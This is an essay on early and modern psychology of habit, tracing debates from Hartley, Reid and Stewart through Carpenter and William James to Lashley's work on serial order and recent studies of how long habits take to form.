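# Habit and deliberate choice: early psychology on how actions become automatic, and the same question about trained AI systems

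## Habit, reflex and will: the question psychologists inherited

A habit is a way of acting that a person or animal acquires by repetition and that a familiar situation triggers. Much of an ordinary day consists of habits. Walking, dressing, writing and speaking once took close attention and now take hardly any. Around 1890, psychologists tried to explain how habitual actions differ from willed ones, how practice turns willed actions into habits, and how far a person can undo a habit. Twentieth-century experimenters turned part of this inquiry into a test for animals, which some researchers now apply to trained AI systems.

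The question was already old in 1890. Eighteenth-century writers had argued over it, and their favourite example was a musician. A good harpsichord player can play a familiar piece while holding a conversation. Does she still will each finger movement, or is the will no longer involved?

### Four kinds of action

A reflex is a movement that a stimulus sets off through the nervous system without the person intending it, such as coughing when a crumb goes down the wrong way. An instinct is a tendency to act that an animal has without learning it. A kitten that has never seen a mouse, for example, will still stalk a trailing piece of string. A habit comes from repetition. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which brought together most of what earlier writers had thought about habit, the American psychologist and philosopher William James gives the example of people who arrive at a friend's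 front door and find that they have taken out their own latchkey. In a voluntary action, the person has an idea of the act or its result before doing it, as when someone remembers that the milk has run out and sets off for the shop.

The same muscles can produce both reflex and deliberate actions. William Carpenter, an English physiologist, pointed out in 1874 that people also cough on purpose, to give a signal or silence a tedious speaker. In these cases, he said, the will only starts the cough, and an automatic mechanism coordinates the separate movements. He added that nobody can sneeze on purpose. So one can't sort actions into kinds just by looking at the movement. They differ in what starts the movement and what keeps it going, which is harder to see.

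### Hartley and Reid: the will drops out

David Hartley (1705–57) was an English physician who published his *Observations on Man* in 1749. His central idea was association. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *David Hartley*, he used the word first for a process in the nerves and then for the way perceptions, thoughts and emotions link up or break apart. In his account, when a sensation, idea or movement has accompanied another movement often enough, it comes to trigger that movement. Hartley attributed this to tiny vibrations in the nerves, but readers can follow the rest of his theory without accepting that explanation.

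Hartley's example is a baby learning to grasp. At first the baby's fingers close on whatever touches the palm. After enough repetitions, the sight of a favourite toy makes the baby grasp, and later the word "grasp" or the sight of the nurse's hand closing does too. Eventually a state of mind that Hartley called the will to grasp brings on the movement at once, and the action is fully voluntary. With further repetition, grasping becomes linked to many small sensations and ideas, most of them too slight for the child to notice, and these can start it without an act of will. Hartley called an action that has gone through all these stages "secondarily automatic", meaning that practice has made it automatic again.

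Hartley thought that voluntariness comes in degrees. An action is most voluntary when it follows the will directly, and less voluntary the more intermediate sensations or ideas it needs. He also held that a secondarily automatic action is still voluntary whenever the person makes an express effort to do it. "Secondarily automatic" therefore describes how someone performs an action on a particular occasion, and the same person may perform it differently on another.

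Hartley's adult example was a person learning the harpsichord. The beginner moves her fingers slowly from key to key, looking at the notes and making a separate decision for every movement. Gradually the movements become associated with one another and with the sight of the notes, and the decisions grow fainter. Eventually she can play while thinking or talking about something else. Hartley concluded that by then no act of will comes between seeing the notes and moving the fingers.

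The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid criticized Hartley's general theory of the mind but agreed with him on this point. In his book on the active powers of man (1788), he classed both habit and instinct as mechanical principles of action. They differ only in origin, since instinct is natural and habit comes from repetition. Wright (2011) notes in *Ideas of Habit and Custom in Early Modern Philosophy* that Reid set aside "habits of art", the skills that practice strengthens, and was thinking chiefly of the bad habits that children pick up by imitation. Locke had drawn a similar distinction a century earlier between habit as an ability, which a person uses intentionally, and habit as a disposition, such as a short temper, which leads to action without intention.

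Reid's best argument is that it takes effort to hold back from a habitual action and often none to do it. The habit carries a person along as a current carries a swimmer. This counts against the view that each habitual movement is caused by its own act of will. If it were, a person could end a habit simply by ceasing to will it, but people who have tried to stop biting their nails have found that this isn't enough.

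The question also mattered for ethics, because if habits run without the will, it is hard to see why anyone deserves credit for good ones. Wright reports that Reid accepted this and refused to count merely habitual kindness as a virtue, and that Kant went further and thought nearly all habits objectionable. Most of their contemporaries disagreed. Joseph Butler, an English moral philosopher, held that habitual actions are voluntary and that virtue consists of them.

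### Stewart: willed, and at once forgotten

Dugald Stewart, who taught philosophy in Edinburgh and admired Reid's views on nearly everything else, replied to both men in 1792. He thought it more reasonable to suppose that an action that begins as voluntary always remains so. In his view, an act of will precedes every movement of the player's fingers, and she doesn't notice these acts because she can't remember them.

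He built this on a theory of memory. Stewart suggested that to remember something, the mind must hold on to it for a certain time and keep other things out, and that people call this effort attention. Something that goes by too fast for attention can therefore be conscious and still leave no memory. People asleep in church can't say what the preacher was talking about, but they all wake if he suddenly stops, so they must have been hearing him. An expert accountant can run his eye over a long column of figures and give the total without being able to recall a single figure, though he must have read them to add them up.

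Stewart then used Hartley's example against him. Even the fastest harpsichord player can play slowly enough to notice every decision, then gradually speed up until she notices none. Either the process stays the same and only gets faster, or at some particular speed an unknown power starts moving her hands. Stewart compared the second idea to claiming that a thrown object passes through every point on its path when it moves slowly, but not when it moves too fast to see.

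I think the strongest argument against Hartley is about a performer who balances rods on his fingers while standing on a wire.

A piece of music has a fixed order, so one can imagine each movement triggering the next. But the rods tip differently every time, so the performer has to see each tilt and correct it. No chain of associated movements could supply the right corrections in advance.

Stewart had an answer to Reid as well. His answer was that a resolution to give up a habit is general and isn't in the person's mind when the old situation recurs, so a present intention prevails over a past one. This explains absent-minded relapses quite well, but it explains less well why someone gives way with the resolution fully in mind.

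Stewart himself raised the obvious objection about speed. He cited a measurement that a person can pronounce about two thousand letters in a minute. If each letter requires its own act of will, that means one act every thirty milliseconds. He replied that the microscope had revealed things so small that no one would have believed in them beforehand, and that a finer memory might likewise reveal acts that now seem too brief to believe in.

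Wright describes physicians who had gone much further, among them Claude Perrault in 1680 and William Porterfield in the 1730s. They held that even the heartbeat is a voluntary action, and that long habit has made us unaware of willing it. Stewart disagreed, because nobody was ever aware of willing a heartbeat. The physiologist Albrecht von Haller had objected to such theories on the grounds that the mind can entertain only one idea at a time. Stewart's version avoids this objection because his performer attends to the rods one after another, very fast, but Carpenter attacked the idea that the mind switches so rapidly between tasks.

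### Carpenter's argument

Carpenter belonged to a group of British writers who saw Hartley as their forerunner. His argument, which James quotes in full, names no opponent except "metaphysicians", but the view he attacks is Stewart's or close to it. If a practised action never ceases to be willed, then when a man walks along deep in thought, either a vanishingly small amount of will keeps his legs going or his will alternates between the thinking and the walking. In the first case, Carpenter said, one may as well admit that the legs go by themselves. The second conflicts with the man's experience, since his train of thought feels perfectly continuous. Even if his will did alternate, the walking would go on without it at intervals, and so would still be automatic.

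The point about small amounts is hasty. The walking might still depend on a small amount of will, just as a gun needs light pressure on the trigger to fire, and Carpenter gives no reason to think that the walking would continue without that will. Stewart had also said that the acts of will were brief, not that they were weak.

The pendulum argument is stronger, but Stewart can answer it too. The train of thought's feeling continuous is evidence only if people would notice the breaks, and his theory is that they forget anything so short. The gaps look like a more serious problem. But Stewart put one act of will before each movement and never required the will to continue until the finger reached the key, so he can allow a gap in which the finger finishes its stroke while the mind is on the conversation. Carpenter needs a gap long enough for a new movement to begin in it, and his argument doesn't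 show that such gaps exist.

So it fails as a refutation. Carpenter's position is still the more attractive, for a different reason. Stewart's acts of will leave nothing in memory and, as far as anyone could tell in 1792, make no difference to what the player does. A theory that requires thirty of them a second needs some sign that they occur. Stewart had defended it by objecting that the alternative appealed to an unknown power. By 1874 Carpenter could suggest what that power was. He proposed that the nervous system grows to suit the way a person exercises it, and then does the work under the will's general direction. His walker steers round lamp-posts and other pedestrians with his mind elsewhere, which suggests that adjusting to the unexpected, the strength of the rod-balancing case, may not need a separate decision each time. (Stewart would say that the walker decides and forgets.) But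 Carpenter's proposal was only a sketch, and James, who accepted it, admitted that nobody could say exactly what the changes in the nerves were.

Carpenter also abandoned the simple division between willed and unwilled action. He called walking automatic when the walker is unaware of it; voluntary when he knows what he is doing and lets it run, ready to turn or stop; and "volitional" when he is so tired that each step takes its own effort. James agreed that a practised movement has no separate act of will behind it, but he thought that faint sensations of the movement remain in consciousness, usually unattended, and draw attention back if something goes wrong. His own contribution was an account of how these sensations might link one movement to the next. Psychologists could not settle by argument whether attention is really absent or only quick and forgotten, and they made headway only with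 an experiment on people who read and wrote at the same time.

Two more of his predecessors were Alexander Bain and Léon Dumont. Bain, a Scottish psychologist, described forming a moral habit as a struggle between two opposed tendencies, in which the learner should above all avoid early defeats. Dumont, a French writer who published an essay on habit in 1876, saw habit in lifeless matter too, such as a coat that takes its wearer's shape or a lock that turns more easily after some use.

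### Two senses of "habit"

From Hartley to Carpenter, the question was how much attention or will an action takes. The early psychologists usually used "habit" to mean an action that runs with little attention. The word now also means an action that persists after its outcome has lost its value.

Acting without attention and acting regardless of the result often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. Taking out the latchkey at the friend's door comes close to being both, since the key's owner isn't attending and the key is no use there. But either can occur without the other. Someone may type a password without thinking about the keys, yet stop typing it on the day she no longer wants what the account gives her. Someone else may have stopped enjoying a news site, notice himself opening it, and open it anyway, with his full attention on what he is doing.

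Reid wrote of habits that take an effort to resist, which brought him closer to the outcome sense of habit than Hartley or Stewart, but he had no way to test for it. Later experimenters tested for it in animals. They trained a rat to work for food, made the food worthless to it, and then watched whether the rat kept working.

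## The practised pianist: James on how a chain of movements becomes automatic

Carpenter didn't explain what brings on the pianist's finger movements in the right order if the pianist doesn't will each one. James thought the feeling of each movement brought on the next. He worked this idea out in the fourth chapter of the *Principles*, and American psychologists of the early twentieth century mostly explained skilled sequences in a similar way.

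### One command and a chain of sensations

Suppose a short piano passage takes seven finger movements, which James labels A to G. Each movement produces a sensation, usually in the muscles, skin or joints, though it can also be the sight of the hand or the sound of the note. He labels the first six sensations a to f.

A beginner makes movement A, feels or hears the result, a, and checks whether she hit the right key. If she did, she decides on movement B and makes it. If not, she goes back. Between each movement and the next, she has to perceive the result and decide what to do, rejecting several wrong movements each time.

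With practice these decisions drop out, and only the first command remains, which James labels V. The sequence then runs:

V → A → a → B → b → C → c → … → G

V brings on movement A, which still produces sensation a, but a now sets off B directly, whether or not the pianist notices it. B produces b, which sets off C, and so on until G, when she usually notices that the passage is over. James compared this to the wave of contraction that passes along the bowels. He thought such a chain was possible because use wears paths in the nervous system, so a current that has often gone from a to B goes there more easily.

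V may be a thought of the first movement or of the finished result, or just the sight of a keyboard close to the hand, so familiar surroundings can start an action that nobody decided on. Whatever V is, it does nothing after A has begun. A pianist with the whole tune in her head would play the other six notes by the same means as one thinking only of the first note. Hartley had said only that movements become associated with one another and with the sight of the notes. James identified one particular link, which made his account easier to test.

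### The two effects of practice

James names two effects of habit. First, it makes movements simpler, more accurate and less tiring. Here he relies on G. H. Schneider, a German writer who published a book on the human will in 1882. Schneider observed that a beginner at the piano moves his whole hand, his forearm and even his head to press a key, and often tightens his stomach muscles too. As the finger movement becomes easier, it needs only a weaker impulse, which affects the finger alone. Schneider added that a good player who gets excited starts moving his head and trunk again, because the stronger impulse spreads.

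Second, people pay less attention to what they do. A fencer has parried before he knows it. Few men can say which sock they put on first, and James couldn't say which way his own door swung, though his hand always moved the right way. The conjuror Robert Houdin practised juggling for a month and then taught himself to read while juggling four balls. Thirty years later, having hardly touched the balls in between, he could still read while juggling three.

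The chain explains the second effect much better than the first. If each sensation sets off the next movement without any check, it is hard to see why the movements should become more accurate. A clumsy B would produce an unusual b, and C would have to follow from that. The two effects can also occur separately, as in people whose handwriting gets worse the more they write.

Houdin is also a poor example for James because juggled balls never come down in quite the same place, so his hands couldn't have been repeating a fixed series of movements. James quotes another case from Carpenter that has the same problem, a pianist who plays a difficult piece at sight. She has never played those notes in that order, so repetition can't have linked the feeling of one note to the movement for the next. It may have linked the look of a printed chord to a position of the hand, which is also a habit but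 not the chain from A to G.

### Undressing for dinner

James's best evidence comes from mistakes. A man takes off his waistcoat in the middle of the day and winds his watch. Very absent-minded people, James reports, have gone to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, but undressed and got into bed. The first few movements were the ones they made every night, and the rest followed. Something similar happened to James when he returned to Paris after ten years. He was in the street where he had gone to school for one winter and fell into thought. When he next noticed his surroundings, he was on the stairs of the building where he had lived at the time, many streets away.

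If even one of these stories is true, a series of actions can run on to its usual end when the person set out to do something else. That counts against the view that a person's present purpose selects every step, because a man whose purpose was selecting the steps would have stopped undressing at his shirt.

We can't tell from the stories how often this happens, because people remember and retell the absurd cases and rarely mention the evenings when someone undressed as far as his shirt and then put on a clean one. James also doesn't say who got into bed or how he heard about it.

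They also can't show what kept the undressing going. Perhaps the feeling of each undone button set off the next movement, as James thought. Or perhaps the first few buttons, or the bedroom itself, called up a complete plan of going to bed, and the man carried it out. He would have ended up in bed either way. The walk in Paris is hard to explain by feelings in the muscles alone, because nobody takes the same number of steps over such a distance twice, and there would have been people and carriages in the way. The sight of each familiar corner must have guided much of the walk. This doesn't contradict James, whose definition allows for sensations of sight, but it makes the chain much looser than the one in his diagram.

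The stories also don't bear on the outcome sense of "habit". Going to bed would count as a habit in that sense only if the man did it knowing it was no use to him, and he presumably gets up once he realises what he has done.

### Faint sensations

Some writers thought the sensations guiding the pianist were only currents in the nerves, too weak to feel. James took from Schneider the view that people do feel them faintly.

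Schneider's example was a woman who knits while she reads or chats. He said that if she were asked how she manages it, she would say that she feels in her hands that she is knitting and how she must knit, not that the knitting goes on by itself. This evidence is weaker because Schneider doesn't report asking anyone and seems to have supplied the answer himself.

His violin example is better. To stop a beginner from raising his right elbow, the teacher has him hold a book under his armpit. At first the beginner drops it when he gets absorbed in the notes. Later he never does, even with all his attention on the music, because the faintest touch of the book is enough to make him keep his arm pressed down. The bow may also slip from a beginner's fingers, but the new sensations bring his attention back to his grip.

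In James's account, the sensations set off the next movement and also give warning when a movement has gone wrong. Schneider's violin cases support the second role, as well as a third, which is keeping up a steady grip or pressure. But holding a book still is very different from playing seven notes in order, and none of these cases shows the feeling of one movement setting off a different one.

Schneider predicted that if a person's hands had no feeling, only ideas could make them move, and the movements would stop when the person began to think of something else.

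### Lashley's patient

In 1917 the American psychologist Karl Lashley published a study of a man with a gunshot wound to the spinal cord. The man had no feeling of movement in one knee, so he couldn't tell when someone else bent or straightened it. Lashley asked him to move the leg by different amounts and at different speeds, and measured the results. The man controlled it about as accurately as people control a normal leg.

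He couldn't feel how far the leg had gone, so he can't have relied on feeling to know when to stop. The command must have set the distance and speed before the leg started moving. This is a serious problem for the view that a person always needs sensation to control the size of a movement.

But it is less of a problem for James than it looks. Lashley's patient was making single movements and attending to them, and Schneider had already granted that an idea could move a limb that has no feeling. To test the chain, one would need someone without feeling in the limb to perform a long-practised series of movements while thinking about something else. (James discussed other patients with numb limbs in his chapter on the will.)

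Lashley and Ball (1929), in *Spinal Conduction and Kinesthetic Sensitivity in the Maze Habit*, came closer to such a test. After rats had learned a maze, the experimenters cut some of the pathways that carry sensation up the spinal cord, and the rats could still run the maze. Unlike the patient's knee movements, running the maze was a learned series of movements. But the rats could still see and smell, so the result is evidence only against the idea that they needed the feelings from their muscles.

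### Sixteen notes a second

Lashley returned to the subject in a 1951 paper, "The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior". In a review with the same title, Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) sort his case against the chain into three arguments. People can move when sensation from the limb is missing. Some series go too fast for each movement to wait for sensation from the last. People's mistakes show that they have already prepared later movements.

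The best-known argument is from speed. Lashley said that a musician's fingers may make sixteen strokes a second, in passages where the order of the fingers keeps changing. That leaves about 62 thousandths of a second between strokes. He said a person needs about 125 thousandths of a second to respond to a touch or a movement of the arm. By the time the pianist could respond to the feeling of one note, she would have played two more.

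Lashley's figure for the fingers is realistic, though near the limit. When Goebl and Palmer (2009) asked twelve pianists to play a melody faster and faster, all of them reached 11.7 notes a second, half reached 14, and only three reached 16, well above the speed marked for one of Chopin's fastest studies. Lashley's argument works even at 11.7 notes a second, because the gap between notes is 85 thousandths of a second, which is still too short.

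The weaker part of Lashley's argument is its use of an eighth of a second, which is how long people take to respond to a signal when an experimenter tells them to. James said that each sensation sets off the next movement as a reflex, and the quickest reflexes in the arm begin in well under a tenth of a second. He could therefore say that Lashley had timed the wrong thing. That reply isn't fully convincing, because the reflex has to begin and the next finger has to reach its key within 62 thousandths of a second. Still, the argument from speed is less conclusive than people often think.

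It also doesn't apply to slower skills. According to the encyclopedia entry *musicianship and other finger skills*, an office typist averages five to seven keystrokes a second, which leaves 140 to 200 milliseconds between keystrokes, long enough for an ordinary reaction. The entry also describes a more damaging problem for James. A skilled typist's fingers move towards more than one key at once, so the second finger sets off before the first has reached its target. The second movement therefore can't be triggered by what James called "the sensation occasioned by the muscular contraction just finished". He would have to say that the beginning of one movement sets off the next, which makes it hard to explain what keeps the keystrokes in order.

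### The alternative: a plan

Lashley concluded that the person has at least part of the series ready before starting it. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this a plan, and they reject the complaint that a plan needs a little man in the head to write it. They say a plan is a memory of what is to come, and is no more mysterious than a memory of what has happened.

The two theories predict different things about the first note. In James's chain, V only has to start A, so a pianist should be able to begin a passage of seven notes as quickly as one of two. If she prepares the whole passage beforehand, the longer one may take longer to begin. Rosenbaum and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. They also cite studies in which the way people made an early movement depended on what they were going to do later. A chain that passes only from each movement to the next can't explain that.

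Repeated notes are another difficulty. Suppose the pianist plays a C with her thumb twice in a tune, followed by an E the first time and a G the second. If the sensation in her thumb is the same both times, it can't determine which note comes next. James could answer that the last three or four sensations act together, but the longer the repeated passage, the more sensations he would need. A pianist following a plan could play the right note because she would know where she was in the tune.

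Rosenbaum and colleagues make the same point with numbers. People easily learn a series such as 123, 234, 345, but find 143, 256, 265 hard. If they learned each series as a chain, with each digit prompting the next, the two should be equally hard, because each has exactly two digits with more than one successor (3 and 4 in the first series, 2 and 6 in the second). The first is easy because learners can use a rule, which is to count three numbers and start again one higher. This rule describes the whole series and isn't contained in any link between one digit and the next.

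For this reason Lashley and his successors thought of plans as having levels. The pianist's plan for the piece contains plans for phrases, which contain the strokes. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate the levels with a slip of the tongue. A baseball announcer who means to say "two outs and one run" says "two out and one runs". He pronounces the misplaced *s* like a *z*, as is normal in "runs", not as the hard *s* of "outs". So he had planned a plural ending, put it on the wrong word, and only then settled how it should sound.

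A plan that is present all at once still has to produce movements one at a time. *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) describes computer models based on Lashley's suggestion that several responses are active together and compete. One simple way to order them is to make the first response the most active, suppress it once it has happened, and let the next most active one follow. Such a system will sometimes type "teh" for "the", as typists do, because *h* and *e* are both active and *e* can come out first. In James's chain, by contrast, the feeling of typing *t* sets off *h* before anything has called up *e*.

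### What survives of James's account

James's two effects of habit still hold, since they describe practised action and both theories have to explain them. His idea of a single command at the start also holds, although the command must now contain much more than he thought. His claim that each sensation triggers the next movement fails as an account of fast playing.

Rosenbaum and colleagues point out, however, that movements that follow a plan can still respond to sensation. When something presses on a walking cat's paw, the cat bends or straightens the leg depending on where the leg is in its step. Schneider's violinist, whose attention returns when the bow slips, is as consistent with a theory of plans as with a theory of chains. And in slow activities such as dressing, the result of one action has plenty of time to prompt the next.

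James was also right that what a person has just done affects what she does next, but this can happen in ways he didn't consider, one of which is mechanical. In *Sequential and Biomechanical Factors Constrain Timing and Motion in Tapping*, Loehr and Palmer asked skilled pianists to tap short sequences at three speeds. Some pairs of fingers are harder to move separately than others. When one finger of such a pair followed the other, the first finger's movement altered the second's and upset its timing.

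Another way is through the plan itself. In an experiment by Jax and Rosenbaum that the review describes, people slid a rod across a table to move an image of their arm on a screen from the centre to a target. Sometimes they had to go round an obstacle, and they often took a curved path on the next trial even if there was no obstacle. The more often and the more recently they had met an obstacle, the wider the needless curve. This resembles undressing for dinner on a smaller scale, but here the path was measured and the history was known. The target was never in the same place twice running, so people were carrying the curve over to movements in a new direction. They were therefore repeating the shape of a path rather than the series of muscle contractions James would have expected. Lashley had made a similar point about handwriting, which people can roughly reproduce with a hand that has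 never practised it.

It is also possible that slow and fast playing depend on different things. Verwey and Dronkers (2018), in *Skill in discrete keying sequences is execution rate specific*, had people practise seven-key sequences to find out whether the time between keystrokes affects how they come to represent the sequence. They concluded that the skill is specific to the speed at which people perform it. This bears on Stewart's argument from the player who slows down, because if slow and fast playing are partly different skills, the decisions the player notices when playing slowly may be absent when she plays fast.

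## Plasticity: how fast habits form and whether they can be changed

James's chain of movements depends on nerve paths that become easier to travel with use. He explained this by the plasticity of the nervous system and used it to give confident advice about when and how people should form habits. More than a century later, psychologists began to check parts of that advice by asking people each day how automatic a small act had become.

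### Paths worn by use

A structure is plastic, in James's sense, if it gives way to an outside influence, but only slowly. The resistance that slowed the change then keeps the structure in its new form. Water isn't plastic, because it takes any shape at once and keeps none. Setting plaster is, and so is a sheet of paper, which folds more easily along an old crease. James thought nervous tissue was exceptionally plastic, and he regarded habit as a matter of physics before it was one of psychology. (Researchers now speak of plasticity in artificial neural networks too, some of which get worse at learning new tasks after long training.)

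The skull shields the brain from pressure and heat, so James reasoned that little can affect it except the blood and the currents that arrive along the sensory nerves. A current that comes in has to go out again, usually to a muscle. He supposed that inert matter along the route resists the current at first, and that each passage clears some of the resistance, as running water clears a drain. On this view, a man who is always putting his hands in his pockets has a well-cleared route from the feeling of standing idle to the muscles of his arms.

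James admitted that he didn't know why a nerve current first takes a particular path. He suggested that currents follow the easiest path open to them, and that chance variations in the brain's nourishment sometimes block that path and send a current somewhere new. He called this explanation "vague to the last degree". He couldn't appeal to the will either, because he held that nobody can do a thing voluntarily until they have done it at least once by reflex or impulse. His theory therefore doesn't properly explain how a new habit starts, which is where someone trying to change a habit most needs help.

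James also thought that habits keep developing during rest. When he was learning a tune, he would reach a point where he could get no further that day, then find after a day or two off that he had improved. He quotes a German writer's remark that we learn to swim in winter and to skate in summer. He thought this happened because living tissue constantly renews itself, and this renewal keeps strengthening a new path after practice has stopped.

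Tiredness could produce the same experience. If fatigue hides some of a learner's improvement, that improvement will show after a rest even if nothing has grown in the meantime. Testing the two explanations would require giving people equal practice with different amounts of rest, then testing them all when fresh. In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, people practised a series of twelve movements on two consecutive days and got faster and more accurate both within a session and from one day to the next. James would have expected this, but everyone had the same night's rest, so the improvement doesn't show what the rest contributed.

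Carpenter proposed that the nervous system grows to suit its use as its material is renewed. He said the same of other parts of the body, citing the unusually flexible joints of people who trained in gymnastics as children. He thought that the brain rebuilds itself faster than any other organ, and that a habit acquired in childhood becomes part of the pattern that later repairs copy, just as skin keeps an old scar after its material has been replaced. James said that Carpenter's proposal put the philosophy of habit "in a nutshell".

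Carpenter's evidence included reports that a severed spinal cord can grow back and work again, which doesn't happen in people. He also thought that the young are easier to train because their brains rebuild so actively, but he said that the brain goes on rebuilding faster than other organs throughout life. He therefore needed another reason why an adult's repairs only copy the old pattern while a child's can change it.

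### "Set like plaster"

James thought people acquire their personal habits, such as pronunciation, gesture and dress, before twenty, and the habits of their profession between twenty and thirty. He said that someone who learns a language after twenty hardly ever loses the foreign accent. By thirty, he wrote, in most people "the character has set like plaster, and will never soften again". He thought this was mostly good, because it keeps miners and fishermen at work they might otherwise abandon.

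James's evidence consists of stories. In one, which he took from Huxley, a joker shouts "Attention!" at a discharged soldier, who brings his hands to his sides and drops his dinner in the gutter. Huxley called this story credible though perhaps untrue. In others, men who have grown old in prison ask to be let back in after their release, and a tiger that escapes from its cage in a railway accident creeps back in.

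These stories may show that long-held habits are strong, but they don't show that age makes them permanent. The old prisoner may have had no home or work to go to. By thirty, many people have also settled into one job and one household, where the same situations recur every day. Their habits might last because their surroundings keep triggering them, and might change if the surroundings did, unlike set plaster, which stays hard anywhere. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* gives this explanation some support. It found that, among people using an app to build various habits, those who kept to more stable circumstances reported more automatic habits.

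James's own life doesn't fit his rule well. Leary (2013), in *A Moralist in an Age of Scientific Analysis and Skepticism*, describes how the young James drifted from art to science to medicine, and how his sister compared him to a blob of mercury. He took his first paid post at about thirty-one. At thirty he drafted a paper arguing that the brain alone produces our actions and our feelings of effort and decision, and at thirty-seven he published an article against that view. Later in life he still described himself as extremely impatient. One life proves little, but James's working habits and opinions changed after thirty while his temperament seems to have stayed the same, and his word "character" covers all three.

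### Rules for changing a habit

James took two of his practical maxims from Bain. The first is to begin a new habit as decisively as possible, for example by making a public promise or taking on commitments that leave no room for the old habit. The second is to allow no exception until the new habit is secure. James compared a lapse to dropping a ball of string while winding it, because a single slip undoes more than many turns can wind again.

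James then added two maxims of his own. The first was that people should act on a resolution at the first opportunity, because he thought the brain changes when they act, not when they resolve to. He applied this to feelings too, so someone moved by a concert should act on the feeling afterwards, even if only by speaking kindly to an aunt. The second was that people should maintain their capacity for effort by doing some small thing every day or two simply because they would rather not do it.

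James urged the rule against exceptions on himself long before he presented it as a consequence of how nerves work. Leary quotes a diary entry from 1870, when James was twenty-eight and had been thinking of suicide. In it, James resolves to believe in free will and warns himself that "one link dropped" from the chain of habit undoes an indefinite number of others.

The rule follows only partly from his theory of nerves. If a woman who is learning to floss forgets one evening, no current passes along the new path, and the path should be about as clear as it was the night before. But if a man who is giving up drink has a drink, a current passes along the old path and clears it further. Bain was thinking of cases like the second, where two powers compete and a gain for the wrong one cancels many gains for the right one. The rule therefore makes good sense for breaking a habit, but much less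 for forming one that has no rival.

James also preferred stopping a habit suddenly to tapering off, provided the person could stand it. He said a desire soon dies if it is never fed, but a few pages later he said nothing we ever do is wiped out. Both can be true if the old path remains but is no longer the easiest one, in which case the person is still at risk of going back to it.

### Eighty-four days of fruit and water

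In *How are habits formed*, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009) followed 96 volunteers in London, aged 21 to 45, for twelve weeks. Nearly all were postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy act they didn't already do and tied it to something that happened once a day. For example, they might eat fruit with lunch or run for fifteen minutes before dinner. Every day they were to report on a website whether they had done it and how far they agreed with statements such as "I do without thinking". Seven of these statements made up the measure of automaticity, which ran from 0 to 42.

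The researchers wanted to test an idea of the American psychologist Clark Hull, who had proposed in the 1940s that each repetition strengthens a habit by less than the one before, until the habit stops growing. Hull's evidence came from group averages, which can mislead. If each person's habit appeared suddenly, but on a different day, the average would still rise smoothly. Lally and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve to each person's scores:

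y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the level at which the score flattens out, b is the distance from the starting score to that level, and c sets the speed. The median values were 35 for a, 30 for b and 0.042 for c. Someone with these values would start at 5 and gain about 1.2 points on the first day, but after a month the daily gain would be only about a third of a point. The curve never quite reaches its plateau, so the researchers calculated when each person got 95 per cent of the way to it. The median was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254.

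The shape of the curve fits James's theory. If practice clears obstructions from a path, the gains should shrink as fewer obstructions remain. James never said how many days this takes, so the 66-day figure neither supports nor contradicts his theory.

The 66-day figure is also less reliable than its fame suggests. It is based on the 39 people whose scores the curve fitted well, out of 82 who supplied enough data. Eight of the others showed no increase, and several groups whose scores the curve fitted poorly had performed their act much less regularly. The study lasted 84 days, and at least a quarter of the 39 had longer times, which are projections. The figure also measures how long people took to approach their own plateau, whatever its level. The lowest plateau among the 39 was 21, the score for answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every item, so a person at that level may have levelled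 off without forming much of a habit.

### One missed day

In the same study, Lally and colleagues tested James's claim that a single lapse undoes many repetitions, as dropping a ball of string undoes many turns of winding. On 140 occasions, someone missed a day after three successful days in a row, and the automaticity score fell by an average of 0.29 points. For 67 of these occasions, there was also a score from after the person had done the act again, and it was on average 0.55 points higher than before the lapse. Over three days without a lapse, the average increase was 0.79 points.

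A single slip, then, doesn't undo the effect of many repetitions, at least when the habit is eating fruit at lunch. James's maxim is too strict for forming new habits, and it might do harm if someone who misses a day decides that the whole attempt has failed. However, Lally and colleagues cite an earlier study of exercise in which missing a whole week predicted less exercise afterwards.

Their volunteers weren't giving anything up, however. Forgetting to eat the fruit doesn't strengthen an opposing habit the way a drink may strengthen the habit of drinking for someone trying to quit. Bain's version of the rule, which is about two powers in conflict, is more plausible, and this result doesn't count against it.

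### Later timings

*Time to Form a Habit*, a 2024 review by Singh, Murphy and colleagues, covers 20 studies of healthy habits with 2,601 participants, but only four of the studies, including Lally's, reported how long a habit took to form. In one on healthy eating, the median was 59 days and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days, but only 23 per cent of the participants reached the researchers' threshold. In a study of daily stretching, the mean was 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. In the fourth, people estimated how long their own habits had taken to form, and the mean was 91 days.

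Singh and colleagues conclude that health habits typically take two to five months to form. They have good grounds for rejecting the popular figure of 21 days, which they trace to the self-help book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. Their own estimate is less certain, because the four studies defined the end point differently and because a median that leaves out people who never formed the habit makes habits look quicker to form than they are. They rated 11 of the review's 20 studies as having a high risk of bias. They also excluded studies of people trying to stop something, so the review provides no evidence about Bain's rule.

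Newer work casts doubt on whether one curve describes everyone. McAlpine, Liddelow and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation*, followed 41 Americans who wanted to exercise more during the lockdowns of 2020. Over twelve weeks, their average automaticity rose only from 2.8 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale. Neither a straight line nor a curve that levels off fitted the data acceptably. People who exercised more often didn't gain automaticity faster, which doesn't fit well with theories that habits grow by repetition. However, the sample was small, and the researchers asked only whether people had exercised in the past two days.

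*HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) had a better record of what people did. For 105 days, 24 inactive adults in Switzerland tried to take a brisk fifteen-minute walk after a cue they had chosen, and recorded the walks on an activity tracker. Their curves also differed greatly. Repetition did raise the automaticity score, as James would expect, but a higher score didn't make people more likely to take the walk. It should have if it measures habit, because a habit is supposed to trigger the act when its cue appears. Either 24 people were too few to show the effect, or the questionnaire misses part of what makes people act.

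In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used records of behaviour instead of questionnaires. They had more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. The data covered over 30,000 gymgoers and over 3,000 hospital workers, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. For each person, a computer program learned which circumstances, such as the day of the week, best predicted the behaviour. The researchers counted a habit as formed when the behaviour had become about as predictable as it would get. This typically took months for gym attendance and weeks for handwashing.

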